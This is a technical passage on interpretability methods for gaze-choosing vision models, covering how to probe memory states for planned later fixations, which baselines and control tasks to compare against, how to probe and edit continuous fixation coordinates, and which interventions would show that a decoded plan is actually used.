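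Finding information about later fixations in $h_t$ doesn't show that the model plans. In the 2014 model, the policy reads only the memory, so past glimpses can affect later fixations only through $h_t$. If they do, $h_t$ must contain information about those fixations, whether or not the model plans.

What can differ is how easy the information is to extract. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of an encrypted message. It has the same mutual information with the sender's plans as the plain text does, but it is useless to a reader who can't break the code. They therefore define information relative to a family $\mathcal V$ of allowed predictors, for instance all linear probes. The uncertainty about $Y$ that remains after seeing $X$ is the average error of the best predictor in the family:

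$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\ \mathbb{E}\bigl[-\log f[X](Y)\bigr]$$

Here $f[X](Y)$ is the probability that the predictor gives to the true answer. Usable information is the improvement over the best predictor that sees nothing:

$$I_{\mathcal V}(X\to Y)=H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid\varnothing)-H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X)$$

If $\mathcal V$ contains every possible function, usable information is ordinary mutual information. If $\mathcal V$ is restricted, computation can create usable information, as decryption does. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) adds that a strongly nonlinear encoding may hold a lot of total information but little usable information.

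For gaze, $X$ is the memory state and $Y$ the second fixation. A successful linear probe then shows that the network has partly converted past glimpses into a later location, but it may have done so for a reason other than planning. The clearest evidence that probing isn't enough comes from language models that complete rhyming couplets. In *Where's the Plan?*, linear probes could read the coming rhyme word at the line break, before the second line began, in the largest models of three families. When the researchers replaced the state at the line break with one from a couplet with a different rhyme, up to 63% of one model's completions switched to the new rhyme. The effect was close to zero in the largest models of the other two families, because they still took the rhyme from the last word of the first line.

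### What to compare a probe with

Each comparison below addresses a different way in which a probe could succeed without a plan.

| The comparison probe receives | If the memory state does clearly better, this explanation fails |
|---|---|
| Only the glimpse number | The model has habits, such as looking low on its third fixation |
| All past glimpses and fixations | The probe works out the location from the inputs |
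| The current priority map | The second fixation is the second peak |
| Only the next fixation | One location usually follows another |
| The memory of an untrained network | The architecture makes the location readable without any learning |
| The real memory state with random labels | The probe memorises its training examples |

Some of these baselines are easy to make too weak. A linear probe on raw pixels will do badly at almost anything, so beating it means little. A stronger baseline would be a trained network that has good visual features but has never chosen a fixation, and so has no plan of its own. Hassler and colleagues have models that learned to classify from random fixations and can follow a scanpath supplied from outside. A researcher could run one of these along another model's scanpath and use its memory to try to predict the other model's next-but-one fixation.

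A linear probe can't easily find the second-highest peak of a priority map, so the comparison should suppress the highest peak, as the model does after a fixation, and then take the highest remaining one. If the policy outputs a map of probabilities, that map is the priority map, and the next-fixation comparison should use only its most probable location.

Subtracting one score from the other can also hide a plan. Suppose the priority map gives the right second fixation on most images, and the memory holds a separate signal only for the exceptions. The memory alone would then score worse than the map. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, solve this by training one probe on the baseline $B$ and another on $B$ and the memory together. The difference estimates what the memory adds:

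$$I_{\mathcal V}(h_t\to\ell_{t+2}\mid B)=H_{\mathcal V}(\ell_{t+2}\mid B)-H_{\mathcal V}(\ell_{t+2}\mid B,h_t)$$

If four locations are equally likely, the uncertainty starts at 2 bits. If a map reduces it to 1.2 bits, and the map and memory together reduce it to 0.7, the memory adds 0.5 bits of information beyond the map. The choice of method can change a conclusion. In the language model RoBERTa, plain subtraction suggested that information about parts of speech fades in later layers, but conditional probing showed that only the part already available from the word itself fades. For planned fixations, the most important measurement uses the priority map as $B$, because the map is the hardest alternative explanation to exclude.

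The random-label comparison comes from Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and trained probes to predict it. Because the labels are random, a probe can learn them only by memorising words. Selectivity is their term for the gap between a probe's accuracy on real labels and its accuracy on random ones. A linear probe scored 97.2% on real labels and 71.2% on random ones, a gap of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a gap of 4.5 points, so its accuracy on real labels was much weaker evidence about the language model. Dropout, the usual way to restrain such probes, did not reliably increase selectivity, but shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units did.

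Gaze has no vocabulary, so the random labels must be tied to something other than words. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), which probes states along a chain of reasoning, uses two designs that carry over well. One gives all states at the same position in the chain the same random label, which a probe can learn only by recognising the position. The other shuffles the true labels among states at the same position. If glimpse number replaced position, the shuffle would preserve how often models look at each location on, say, the third fixation, but break the link between those locations and the particular image.

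The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still presents control tasks as the check on probe accuracy, but they have critics. Pimentel and colleagues argue that a better probe always gives a better estimate of the information present, so limiting the probe makes no sense. This is right for mutual information, but mutual information can't answer the question here. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises a more practical objection. Its probing method scored 74.48% on random labels, which would make it the least selective of the methods compared, although the study's other tests suggested the opposite. The researchers attribute the conflict to the assumption behind control tasks that the representation can't encode random labels, but it would be wrong to drop the control for that reason.

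 Selectivity is best read alongside the other comparisons, and a low value is a reason to look closer.

### Agents whose plans are known

Before applying these methods to a model whose plans are unknown, a researcher can test them on agents built to plan and agents that can't plan. The methods should detect planning only in the agents built to plan.

Agents that can't plan are easy to find. *Task-driven Processing with Coarse-to-Fine Glimpse-based Active Perception* (2026) includes a stage that chooses where to look using only a priority map with inhibition of return. The first map determines the whole sequence of coarse looks, so adding the memory to a properly masked map should not improve a probe's predictions. If a method detects a plan in this stage, the result is a false positive.

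Two models by Rangrej and Clark (2021) serve the same purpose. The agent in *Visual Attention in Imaginative Agents* imagines many complete scenes that fit the glimpses so far and, by a rule fixed in advance, looks next where those scenes disagree most. The model in *Probabilistic Hard Attention Model For Sequentially Observed Scenes* predicts the features of unseen regions and picks the location with the highest expected gain in information about the class. Both consider only the next look, so neither can stand in for a planner. But both compute something about unseen parts of the image, which makes them harder tests than a simple map.

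The myopic policy of Hassler and colleagues is a trained example. It learned inhibition of return, although *Modeling human visual search* (2020) says that this has to be added by hand to greedy search models and arises naturally from longer-sighted objectives.

A positive control is harder to obtain, because the agent must keep its plan as well as make one. *Modeling human visual search* contrasts greedy models with the searcher of Hoppe and Rothkopf, which plans more than one eye movement ahead. On small images, such a searcher could find the best pair of fixations. The simplest control would then store both locations in a memory vector, fixate the first, and move the second into its place. Multiplying the vector by a random rotation would spread each location over many units, as a trained network might. A linear probe should recover the second location, and the agent should still fixate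 it after a blanked glimpse. A second version could discard the plan and search again after every fixation, as *SCOUT* does. Comparing the two versions would show which results depend on storage and which on planning.

Hand-built memories are tidier than learned ones, so a trained positive control is also necessary. Wu and colleagues show how to design one with an artificial task. A language model receives a number $x$ at each step, and a later output may require the sum of $\sin(10x)$ over the previous ten steps. The sine doesn't help with the output at the step when $x$ arrives, and it has almost no correlation with $x$, so a linear probe can't compute it from the input. Probes still found it at that step in the ordinarily trained model. When every output required the sum, this model's error was 0.0074. A model trained without passing gradients back to earlier steps had an error of 1.26,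 no better than always answering zero.

A gaze version could show two coloured marks in the first glimpse. If the colours match, the useful third fixation is at the top of the image, and if they differ, it is at the bottom. The second fixation goes somewhere else, to collect a piece of the answer. With two equally common colours, the best linear probe on the colours themselves gives each location a probability of 50%, so the colours contain no linearly usable information about the third fixation. If a linear probe could read that location from the network's memory before the second fixation, the network would have worked it out early. A failure would be harder to interpret, since the network could store the two colours and compare them only when choosing the third fixation. Training a copy of the network with an extra output that must name the third fixation in advance would show whether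 the probe can find the location when the network does store it.

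## How can a fixation in continuous space be probed and edited?

The Sokoban probes had one vector for each of five values, but a policy that outputs coordinates can fixate at any point, such as 0.31 or 0.32 of the image's width, so each position can't have its own vector. The probe and the edit therefore both have to use distances between positions.

### A policy that chooses position and zoom

AdaGlimpse, the system of Pardyl and colleagues, is a demanding test case because it chooses how far to zoom as well as where to look. Each action is a point $(x,y,z)$ in the unit cube $[0,1]^3$. The first two numbers give the top-left corner of a square glimpse, and the third sets the length $d$ of its side:

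$$z=\frac{d-d_{\min}}{d_{\max}-d_{\min}}$$

At $z=0$ the camera zooms in fully, and at $z=1$ it takes its widest view. All glimpses have the same number of pixels, so a wide one is coarse.

The system learns by Soft Actor-Critic, a reinforcement learning algorithm that trains an actor network to choose actions and a critic network to estimate the total reward that will follow. Training also rewards the actor for entropy, or variety in its choices. A larger entropy bonus makes the glimpses more varied, which limits how well any probe can predict them. Because the critic's estimate covers later glimpses, a probe of the critic might well find information about them. This would not be evidence of a plan in the actor, because the critic shares no parameters with the actor and is not needed for choosing glimpses after training.

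AdaGlimpse has no recurrent vector in which to store a plan. At every step, a vision transformer re-encodes all the patches seen so far. The actor then receives each patch's pixels, coordinates, importance score and latent vector (the transformer's output for that patch). To test which inputs matter, Pardyl and colleagues replaced each with its average over the dataset. Replacing the latent vectors lowered ImageNet accuracy from 77.54% to 61.82%, and replacing the coordinates lowered it to 68.25%. Accuracy stayed within a percentage point when they replaced either the pixels or the importance scores. A search for information about later fixations could start with the latent vectors and coordinates, and with the layer where the actor pools them.

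Like those of Hassler and colleagues' policy head, the actor's activations do not carry over to the next step, so editing them can affect the second fixation only by changing the first glimpse. A researcher can still test whether the actor computes a second fixation while selecting the first.

AdaptiveNN, by Wang and colleagues, is better suited to a lasting edit. It updates its memory by addition, and each feature from a glimpse changes only a 5-by-5 block of memory positions around it, so an edit far from the next fixation would stay in the memory. AdaptiveNN also outputs continuous coordinates, though its glimpses have a fixed size. During training it draws each fixation from a Gaussian with a learned centre and a preset spread, and at test time it uses the centre.

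Other systems choose fixations from a grid. Saccader (2019) picks among candidate patches, and the search model of Pourrahimi and colleagues uses a 10-by-10 grid. Hassler and colleagues chose a 64-by-64 map over coordinates because a map is a natural way to represent the model's uncertainty about where to look. A single Gaussian with a fixed spread can't give high probability to two distant places without also giving it to the space between them.

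### Why a regression probe can point between two plans

A probe that predicts coordinates by minimising squared error has a similar limitation. Suppose the second look falls at $x=0.2$ on half the images and at $x=0.8$ on the rest, and the probe cannot tell which from the memory state. If it answers $a$, its expected squared error is

$$\tfrac12(a-0.2)^2+\tfrac12(a-0.8)^2=(a-0.5)^2+0.09$$

The expected error is lowest at $a=0.5$, where the model never fixates. A prediction of 0.2 would be exactly right half the time, but its expected error is 0.18, twice the error at 0.5.

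A probe's prediction is harder to interpret when the memory state only partly determines the fixation. Suppose the state implies a probability $p$ of looking at 0.8 and otherwise looking at 0.2. The best prediction is then the mean, $0.2+0.6p$. A prediction of 0.65 could therefore mean a 75% chance of looking at 0.8, or a definite plan to look at 0.65. An edit that raises the prediction from 0.5 to 0.65 might only raise the probability of looking at 0.8 from 50% to 75%, without moving either location.

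AdaGlimpse may well produce such targets. In image reconstruction, its first glimpse usually covers the whole image, and the next four concentrate on four different parts. If the order of those parts varies from image to image, a regression probe at lag 2 could predict a location near the middle of the image. If the order hardly varies, a probe given only the glimpse number would do well, and the memory state would add little.

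### Grids, mixtures and heat maps

Three other output formats can represent two likely places at once.

| Probe output | Answer when 0.2 and 0.8 are equally likely | Usual score | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid of cells | 50% in each of two cells | Log probability of the correct cell | A near miss costs as much as a distant one |
| Mixture density | Two bell curves of equal weight | Log density at the true location | The score can grow without limit as the curves narrow |
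| Heat map | Two peaks | Log probability, with the target blurred over nearby positions | It needs activations tied to image positions |

A grid is the simplest choice, but fine grids need a lot of data. A linear probe on the 2014 model's 256-number memory needs 25,600 weights for a 10 by 10 grid and more than a million for a 64 by 64 grid.

A mixture density separates two things that regression confuses, how likely a location is and where it is:

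$$p(\ell\mid h)=\sum_k \pi_k(h)\,\mathcal N\bigl(\ell;\mu_k(h),\sigma_k^2\bigr)$$

Here $\pi_k$ is the weight of curve $k$, $\mu_k$ its centre and $\sigma_k$ its width. In the example, two curves of width 0.05 give a density of 3.99 at 0.2, while the best single Gaussian gives 0.81. Halving the width of the two curves doubles their density there to 7.98. If the fixations fall at exactly two points, the probe can keep improving its score by narrowing its curves, so the researcher should set a minimum width. Sharply peaked probability maps also made density-based scores unreliable when Hassler and colleagues compared policies, so they measured the distance between the chosen locations as a percentage of image width.

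A heat-map probe applies one weight vector at every position and turns the scores into probabilities. Applied to the memory in Hassler and colleagues' model, it would need only 128 weights, which makes it the closest equivalent to the Sokoban probe. In AdaGlimpse, it could score the latent vectors of patches, but only where the model has already looked. A first glimpse made of four patches would give the probe only four coarse locations to score.

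Predictions in all these formats can also be scored more simply, by the share that land within some distance of the true fixation. A radius of 0.1 image widths covers about 3% of the image, so random guesses rarely succeed, but always guessing the centre may do much better. Reporting the score at several radii keeps the result from depending on one arbitrary choice.

Zoom complicates measuring the distance between fixations. If a glimpse's corner is at 0.2 of the image's width, its centre is at 0.3 when its side is 0.2, and at 0.5 when its side is 0.6. Researchers should therefore convert corners to centres before comparing fixations. The same miss also matters more for a narrow glimpse. Intersection over union, which divides the area two squares share by the total area they cover, is 0.33 after a sideways shift of 0.1 for squares of side 0.2, and 0.71 for squares of side 0.6. This score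 reflects both position and zoom, but it is zero whenever the squares don't overlap, however far apart they are, so the distance between centres is still useful.

### The smallest edit that moves the reading

Suppose a linear probe reads the later location as $Wh+b$, and a researcher wants it to read a chosen location $c$ instead. Many edits $\delta$ would achieve this, and the shortest one disturbs the network least. Only the directions in the rows of $W$ affect the reading. Any part of $\delta$ at right angles to them adds length for nothing, so the shortest edit has the form $\delta=W^\top\lambda$. Putting this into $W(h+\delta)+b=c$ gives $WW^\top\lambda=c-Wh-b$, and therefore

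$$h'=h+W^\top(WW^\top)^{-1}(c-Wh-b)$$

For one coordinate, a probe with $W=(0.1,\,0.2)$ and $b=0$ outputs $0.1+0.4=0.5$ when the state is $h=(1,\,2)$. Changing the output to 0.8 requires an increase of 0.3. Since $WW^\top=0.05$, the edit is $0.3/0.05=6$ times $W$, or $(0.6,\,1.2)$. The new state is $(1.6,\,3.2)$, which gives $0.16+0.64=0.8$. This edit has length 1.34, compared with 1.5 for changing only the second number in $h$ and 3 for changing only the first.

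With two coordinates, the directions for $x$ and $y$ may overlap. The inverse matrix corrects for this, so a researcher can move the reading of $x$ without moving that of $y$. The formula also works for a grid, where $W$ is the target cell's weight vector minus the current cell's. The edit then raises the target cell's score relative to the current cell's. With a mixture, the researcher can either move a curve's centre or change its weight.

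*Pretty Linear Liars* uses this shortest edit in one of its experiments, and its analysis explains how the edit can change the reading but not the behaviour. Split the activations into uncorrelated directions (their principal components). A regression probe then gives each direction the weight

$$w=\frac{\text{covariance with the target}}{\text{variance}+\lambda/n}$$

where $n$ is the number of examples and $\lambda$ the penalty on large weights. In ordinary least squares $\lambda$ is zero, so a direction in which the activations hardly vary can get a huge weight from a tiny, accidental covariance.

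Suppose the state in the example has a third number that stays near zero, the network ignores it, and the probe gives it a weight of 2. The shortest edit is now about $(0.007,\,0.015,\,0.148)$. The probe's output is still 0.8, but only about 1% of the change comes from the two numbers that the network uses.

The study also tested birth years as a continuous target in a real language model, Llama-2-7B, using prompts that named people. Swapping one person's value for another's along the ordinary probe's direction left an error of 13.7, the same as with no edit. A penalised probe reduced the error to 7.1, and a direction trained on the results of the edits reduced it to 6.4. The study recommends choosing the penalty by how well the edits work. In a gaze experiment, that choice should use different images from the final test, or it will inflate the result.

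*Refit the Probe* (2026) describes a more mundane error, in which the probe and the edit worked on different vectors. In the last block of a language model, the software returned activations after a normalisation step, while the edit changed them before it.

### Measuring partial success

With coordinates, a yes-or-no success rule like the one used in Sokoban would treat a fixation that moves most of the way to its target like one that doesn't move. A better measure is the displacement achieved as a share of the displacement requested:

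$$R=\frac{(\ell'-\ell)\cdot\Delta}{\lVert\Delta\rVert^2}$$

Here $\ell$ and $\ell'$ are the later fixations without and with the edit, and $\Delta$ is the requested displacement. Setting $c$ to the probe's current reading plus $\Delta$ keeps the probe's error out of the request. An $R$ of 1 means the fixation moved as far as requested in that direction, and a negative $R$ means it moved the wrong way. If the request is 0.3 to the right and the fixation moves 0.12 to the right, $R$ is 0.4. The average would also be 0.4 if the edit worked fully on 40% of images and did nothing on the rest, so the spread of $R$ matters as much as its mean.

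The change in log density at the target can reveal an effect even when the model rarely looks there. For a Gaussian policy whose centre moves from $\mu$ to $\mu'$, it is

$$\Delta\log p(c)=\frac{\lVert c-\mu\rVert^2-\lVert c-\mu'\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

With a spread of $\sigma=0.1$ and a target at 0.8, moving the centre from 0.5 to 0.6 raises the log density at the target by 2.5. This makes a fixation there about 12 times as likely, although most fixations still fall well short. The change in log density is the same kind of graded measure used to find the forgotten moves in the chess network. AdaptiveNN outputs a single point at test time, so it has no density to measure then, but a researcher could use the Gaussian from its training. For a grid policy, the equivalent is the change in the log of the total probability within the chosen radius.

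A researcher can also vary the edit's strength by adding $\alpha\delta$ for several values of $\alpha$, say from 0 to 1.5, and plotting how far the fixation moves. If the network uses the probe's direction to encode a location, the fixation should move steadily as $\alpha$ grows. If the fixation instead stays at 0.2 and then jumps to 0.8, the edit has probably switched the model between two candidate locations.

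As in Sokoban, random directions of the same length as the real edit can serve as a control. *Refit the Probe* compares its probe directions with hundreds of random ones to obtain a p-value. If the probe's direction beats all 200 controls, $p$ is about 0.005. But random directions are easy to beat, because in a 256-dimensional memory a random vector typically has only about a sixteenth of its length along any given direction, and the network may ignore much of the rest. A stricter control would use random vectors that vary in the same way as the network's natural activations.

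The strength of an edit should be set relative to the size of a model's activations, so that models whose activations differ in size can be compared. In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) edit patch representations in vision transformers and set the strength as a fraction of the overall size of the patch embeddings. They use the same budget for both editing methods they compare.

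### When a straight edit leaves the normal range

The shortest edit moves the state in a straight line, but the states that encode different locations may lie on a curve. Suppose a network stores a planned $x$ as the point $(\cos\pi x,\ \sin\pi x)$, so that all its natural states lie on a half circle of radius 1. If the values of $x$ are spread evenly, a linear probe will use only the first number. An edit meant to move the plan from 0.2 to 0.5 then changes $(0.81,\,0.59)$ to $(0,\,0.59)$. The network never produces this state, because its natural state for 0.5 is $(0,\,1)$. Continuing the edit to 0.8 returns the state to the half circle at $(-0.81,\,0.59)$. The edit to 0.8 could therefore work even if the smaller edit to 0.5 fails.

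Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, edited a network that predicts video frames of a car in a valley. The car's position is continuous, like a fixation. When they moved along a straight line between the activations for two positions, the predicted frames showed a blurred or ambiguously placed car, which then jumped to the end point. When they followed a curve fitted through the average activations for each position, the car moved smoothly up the hill.

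*Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), a study of image generators, gives a formula for such an edit:

$$h'=h+\gamma\bigl(e(h)+\alpha\bigr)-\gamma\bigl(e(h)\bigr)$$

The function $e$ computes the current position along the curve, and $\gamma$ converts a position into a point in activation space. If the curve is a straight line, the formula reduces to adding a fixed vector. Fixations have two coordinates, so they would need a surface instead of a curve. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted a surface to a language model that had learned a 5-by-5 grid from its prompt, and moving along one axis had little effect on the other. Fitting a surface for gaze would require many examples of each planned location, so the labels would have to be good.

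Small straight edits may still be adequate. On artificial surfaces, *Curveball Steering* (2026) found that straight edits failed badly only when the curvature was high, and that stronger edits pushed points further off the surface. An effect that grows with edit strength and then collapses would be consistent with this problem.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that several common kinds of edit push activations outside their natural range. They describe measurements that a gaze experiment could use as follows:

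1. Collect unedited memory states from the same glimpse number, preferably ones where the model's own later fixation is near $c$.
2. Find the edited state's nearest neighbours among them, and the few directions that account for 95% of the neighbours' variation.
3. Measure how far the edited state lies from the flat patch that those directions define.
4. Compute the same distance for natural states left out of step 1. If the edited states lie much further away, the edit has left the normal range.

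A large distance from the flat patch does not always matter, because the next layer may ignore the directions involved. Researchers can check by moving the edited state back onto the patch and running the network again. In one case, using a small artificial network, Grant and colleagues changed the network's decision by adding the difference between two class averages, but the edit worked only by switching on a unit that no natural example of the target class activates. When they projected the edited state back into the natural range, the decision no longer changed. If a gaze edit lost its effect in the same way, the original shift in fixation would not be evidence that the model had stored a plan there.

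## Which interventions would show that a planned fixation is used?

Suppose a probe reads a model's second fixation from its memory and beats every baseline. A researcher can then edit the memory until the probe reads a different location, and let the model carry on. Three tests, in rising order of strength, show whether the model uses what the probe found:

1. The carry-out test asks whether the second fixation moves to the location written into memory.
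2. The blank test asks whether it still moves there when the glimpse in between shows nothing useful.
3. The lead-up test asks whether the first fixation changes too, to one that suits the new second fixation.

Nobody appears to have run these tests on a gaze model. The predictions below therefore follow from argument, and the protocol is a proposal.

A model can pass the carry-out test fairly easily without a plan, because an edit might only change how it reacts to the next glimpse, for instance by making it more sensitive to whatever lies near the new location. The blank test rules this out. But a model with a lasting priority map can pass both tests, because a raised peak in the map stays raised through a blank glimpse. Only the lead-up test checks whether the later fixation affects the choice of the earlier one.

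Research on language models has a similar requirement. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* requires that a representation cause the model to write the planned word and also to write a context that the word fits. The second effect is called "backward planning". This definition draws on an experiment by Lindsey and colleagues, in which editing the planned rhyme of a couplet changed both the rhyme and the words before it. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* requires that suppressing a representation of a future word change the next word the model writes.

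A model that plans but doesn't store its plan can pass the lead-up test and fail the other two. For example, it might search for the best pair of fixations, make the first, and then search again. An edit during the first search could then change the first fixation but have no remaining effect by the second.

### Belief edits and plan edits

An intervention can move fixations by changing the model's representation of what is in the image (a belief edit) or by changing only its representation of where to look later (a plan edit). A belief edit would move fixations even in a model that never plans, so that movement would not show that the model uses a planned fixation.

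This happens easily in the six-cell task, where each look covers three neighbouring cells. The target probabilities for cells 1 to 6 are 0.15, 0.15, 0.22, 0.20, 0.14 and 0.14, so a myopic agent looks at cell 3 and then at cell 5. If an edit moves 0.02 of probability from cell 2 to cell 5, a first look at cell 4 finds the target with probability 0.58 and a first look at cell 3 with probability 0.55, so the agent starts at cell 4. Cells 1, 2 and 6 remain, and the best second look is at cell 2.

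This tiny edit to the agent's belief changed the second look from cell 5 to cell 2 and also changed the first look. A researcher who intended the edit to encode "second look at cell 2" might report that the agent had rearranged its plan, although it chose each look for its immediate benefit.

Researchers therefore need to check whether a plan edit also changes the model's beliefs. In this task, they could use a separate probe to read the six probabilities before and after the edit. In digit classification, they could do the same with the model's answer and a probe's reading of which strokes the model has seen. If these change, the trial provides no evidence about planning.

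### What the six-cell agent should do

A planning agent looks at 2 and then 5, and finds the target every time. We can predict its response to a plan edit by assuming that it treats the written second look as fixed and picks the best first look to go with it. The table gives the chance of finding the target with each pair of looks.

| Second look written in | Start at 2 | Start at 3 | Start at 4 | Start at 5 | Best start |
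|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.72 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 5 |
| 3 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.85 | 5 |
| 4 | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 2 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.48 | 2 |

Writing "second look at cell 2" should therefore move the planning agent's first look from cell 2 to cell 5, at the far end of the row, even though the edit mentions only cell 2. In an agent with a myopic priority map, the same edit raises the score of cell 2, so the agent either looks there at once or, if the edit is too weak for cell 2 to beat cell 3, still looks at cell 3 first.

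A map of total reward that ranks cell 2 first and cell 5 a close second could still produce the same results as the planner. A probe for the second look would read out the second-ranked cell. The edit could move cell 2 to second place by raising cell 5's value above it, and the first look would then move to cell 5, as it does in the planner.

Writing "second look at cell 3" separates the two. On the map, the edit has to raise cell 3 to second place. Cell 2 stays on top, so the agent still starts at 2. If the edit raises cell 3 too far, the agent starts at 3. The planner should start at 5 instead, because looking at 5 and 3 finds the target with probability 0.85, compared with 0.72 for 2 and 3. An experiment should include both edits.

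In the carry-out test, once the first look has moved to cell 5, cell 2 is the best second look with or without an edit, so looking there doesn't show that the edit had an effect. The researcher can avoid this problem by forcing the first look to cell 3. An unedited agent would then look at 5, so a second look at 2 would show an effect.

| Result of writing "second look at cell 2" | What it supports |
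|---|---|
| First look moves from 2 to 5, and does the same when the edit names cell 3 | The agent fits its first look to a later one |
| First look moves from 2 to 5, but stays at 2 or goes to 3 when the edit names cell 3 | A map of total reward |
| First look moves from 3 to 2 | A myopic priority map |
| First look stays put; after a forced look at 3, the second goes to 2 even with a blank glimpse | A stored location that doesn't affect the first look, or a lasting priority map |
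| As above, but only with the real glimpse | The edit changed the reaction to that glimpse |
| First look moves to 5 under both edits; after a forced look at 3, the second goes to 5 as usual | The agent plans, but works out its plan again after each look |
| The decoded probabilities change too | Nothing about planning |
| No fixation changes | No use of this representation, or a failed edit |

### Editing a recurrent model

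In the 2014 attention model, the centre of the next fixation is a linear function of the memory, $W_\pi h_t + b_\pi$. Any edit $\delta$ to $h_t$ therefore shifts the next fixation by $W_\pi\delta$ at once. That shift is simple arithmetic and could happen in a model with no plan. To rule it out, the edit should leave the policy's current output unchanged, along with the decoded beliefs:

$$W_2\,\delta=\Delta,\qquad W_\pi\,\delta=0,\qquad W_B\,\delta=0$$

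Here $W_2$ is the probe for the second fixation, $\Delta$ is the requested change in that probe's output, and $W_B$ is a probe for the beliefs. If we stack the three matrices into $A$ and the right-hand sides into $d$, and the rows of $A$ are independent, the shortest edit that meets all the conditions is $\delta=A^\top(AA^\top)^{-1}d$. With two coordinates for each fixation and six probabilities, there are at most ten conditions on 256 numbers, so many edits usually satisfy them all.

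If this edit is many times longer than the shortest edit without the extra conditions, the probe was detecting almost nothing beyond the model's beliefs and next fixation, and there may be no separate plan to edit.

An edit that meets these conditions cannot affect the first look until the memory has updated at least once. This is a problem because the model updates its memory only once per glimpse. An edit to $h_t$ comes too late for the lead-up test, and an edit to $h_{t-1}$ has only one update to spread through.

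The Sokoban network had more time, with three ticks before every move, and its decoded plan improved when Bush and colleagues gave it extra thinking steps. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* describes a related test in which feeding such a network its first observation ten times raised its solve rate by 4.7%.

A gaze model could get extra time in the same way, by receiving the same glimpse and coordinates again:

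$$h^{(0)}=h_t+\delta,\qquad h^{(k+1)}=f\bigl(h^{(k)},g_t\bigr)$$

After each repeat, the researcher would record where the policy would look next. In a planner, that location should move from cell 2 to cell 5 as the edit spreads. The researcher would also need an unedited run with the same repeats, because the model may treat a repeated glimpse as a second visit and lower the priority of the glimpsed location. In AdaptiveNN, which adds each glimpse to its memory, a repeat would also count the same evidence twice. Training a model with a varying number of repeats would make the test fairer.

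The full procedure would then be:

1. Choose images on which planning and myopic policies start in different places, and run the model to $h_t$.
2. Add the edit, repeat the glimpse a few times, and record the first fixation for the lead-up test.
3. From the same edited state, force a chosen first fixation. Continue once with the real glimpse and once with a blank one, and record the second fixation each time.
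4. Repeat everything without an edit and with random edits that meet the same conditions.

Whether an edit appears to work can depend on when it is made. *A recurrent vision transformer shows signatures of primate visual attention* (2025) describes a model that receives a cue and later responds to a change. Altering the model's attention when the change occurred affected its behaviour, but altering it at the cue had minimal effect. A gaze experiment should therefore try the edit at several points before the fixation it is meant to influence.

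It also matters which part of the memory the researcher edits. In the LSTM of Hassler and colleagues, the policy reads the hidden state but not the cell state. Editing only the hidden state reaches the policy immediately, but the change may fade because the next update starts from the old cell state. If the network has already computed the hidden state, editing only the cell state is too late to affect the next fixation. The researcher should therefore edit the cell state and then recompute the hidden state from it.

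The edit can be added once, to test whether the network keeps the new location by itself, or again after every update, which is more forceful. Bush and colleagues repeated parts of their edits in this way. In a gaze model, the researcher should stop before the first fixation. After that, the edited location is the next fixation, so another edit would steer the gaze directly. If the memory stores locations by lag, the same vector would instead write the third fixation. If a repeated edit works and a single one does not, the network is probably overwriting the new location, much as the Sokoban network replaced poor plans when researchers stopped forcing them.

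### Patching between two images

Activation patching uses a memory state from a real run instead of an invented one. If two images are identical everywhere the first glimpse covers, including its blurred surroundings, the model has the same memory and policy output for both after that glimpse. If the second glimpse then lands in the same place in both images but the content there differs, the two memories differ only because of that glimpse.

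Suppose the second glimpse contains two coloured marks. If they match, the fourth fixation should go to the top of the image, and otherwise to the bottom. The third fixation goes to the same place in either case, and the model sees the same thing there. After the second glimpse, the researcher copies the memory from a run where the marks match into a run where they don't. If the fourth fixation then goes to the top, something in the copied memory determined where it went.

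This is still partly a belief edit, since the copied memory also includes the colours. Swapping between a red pair and a blue pair is a useful control because it changes the colours but not where the model should look, so the fourth fixation should stay the same.

A stronger version adds a third mark that shows whether a match means "top" or "bottom". If all combinations are equally common, each colour, each rule, and a match or mismatch appear equally often in images where the model should look at the top and in those where it should look at the bottom. The difference between the average memories for the two groups then mostly reflects the planned location, and the researcher can patch along that direction alone.

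The closest existing experiment concerns the current location. *Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (2026) studies Molmo-7B, a vision-language model that points at objects by writing their coordinates. The researchers replaced the attention map for one point with the map for another and measured how much more likely the model became to write the second point's coordinates. A group of attention heads in layer 19 had a significant effect. Making the same swap one point earlier would be a version of the carry-out test.

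### What the architecture rules out

For some models, we can partly answer this question from the architecture alone. In the model of Hassler and colleagues, the policy head reads each memory map afresh, so a stored plan could persist only in the memory, and the reward for fixations never trains the memory. An edited location could still pass the carry-out and blank tests if the memory holds information about the image rather than a plan, such as a record that a region needs a closer look.

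The lead-up test looks even less promising. Each memory position updates separately, so repeating a glimpse cannot spread an edit to other positions. The policy head would have to spread it in a single pass, using three convolutions and a final layer that processes each position separately. If those convolutions have the common 3-by-3 size and no other layer combines distant positions, each location's score depends on a patch of only 7 by 7 positions in a 64-by-64 map. An edit could change whether a nearby location is chosen next, but it could not favour a distant location that complements the edited one.

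The model's training is also myopic, which makes it a good negative control. If it seemed to pass the lead-up test, the most likely explanation would be a flaw in the method. A model more likely to plan would use the fixation reward to train its memory, credit each fixation for later gains, and update its memory several times per glimpse.

### Could a successful edit mislead?

An edit can produce the predicted behaviour through a route that the network does not normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows this with a network of three hidden units that copies its input $x$ to its output. The hidden units hold $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is twice the second unit plus the third. Only the third unit passes the input to the output, because the first has no connection to the output and the second is always zero.

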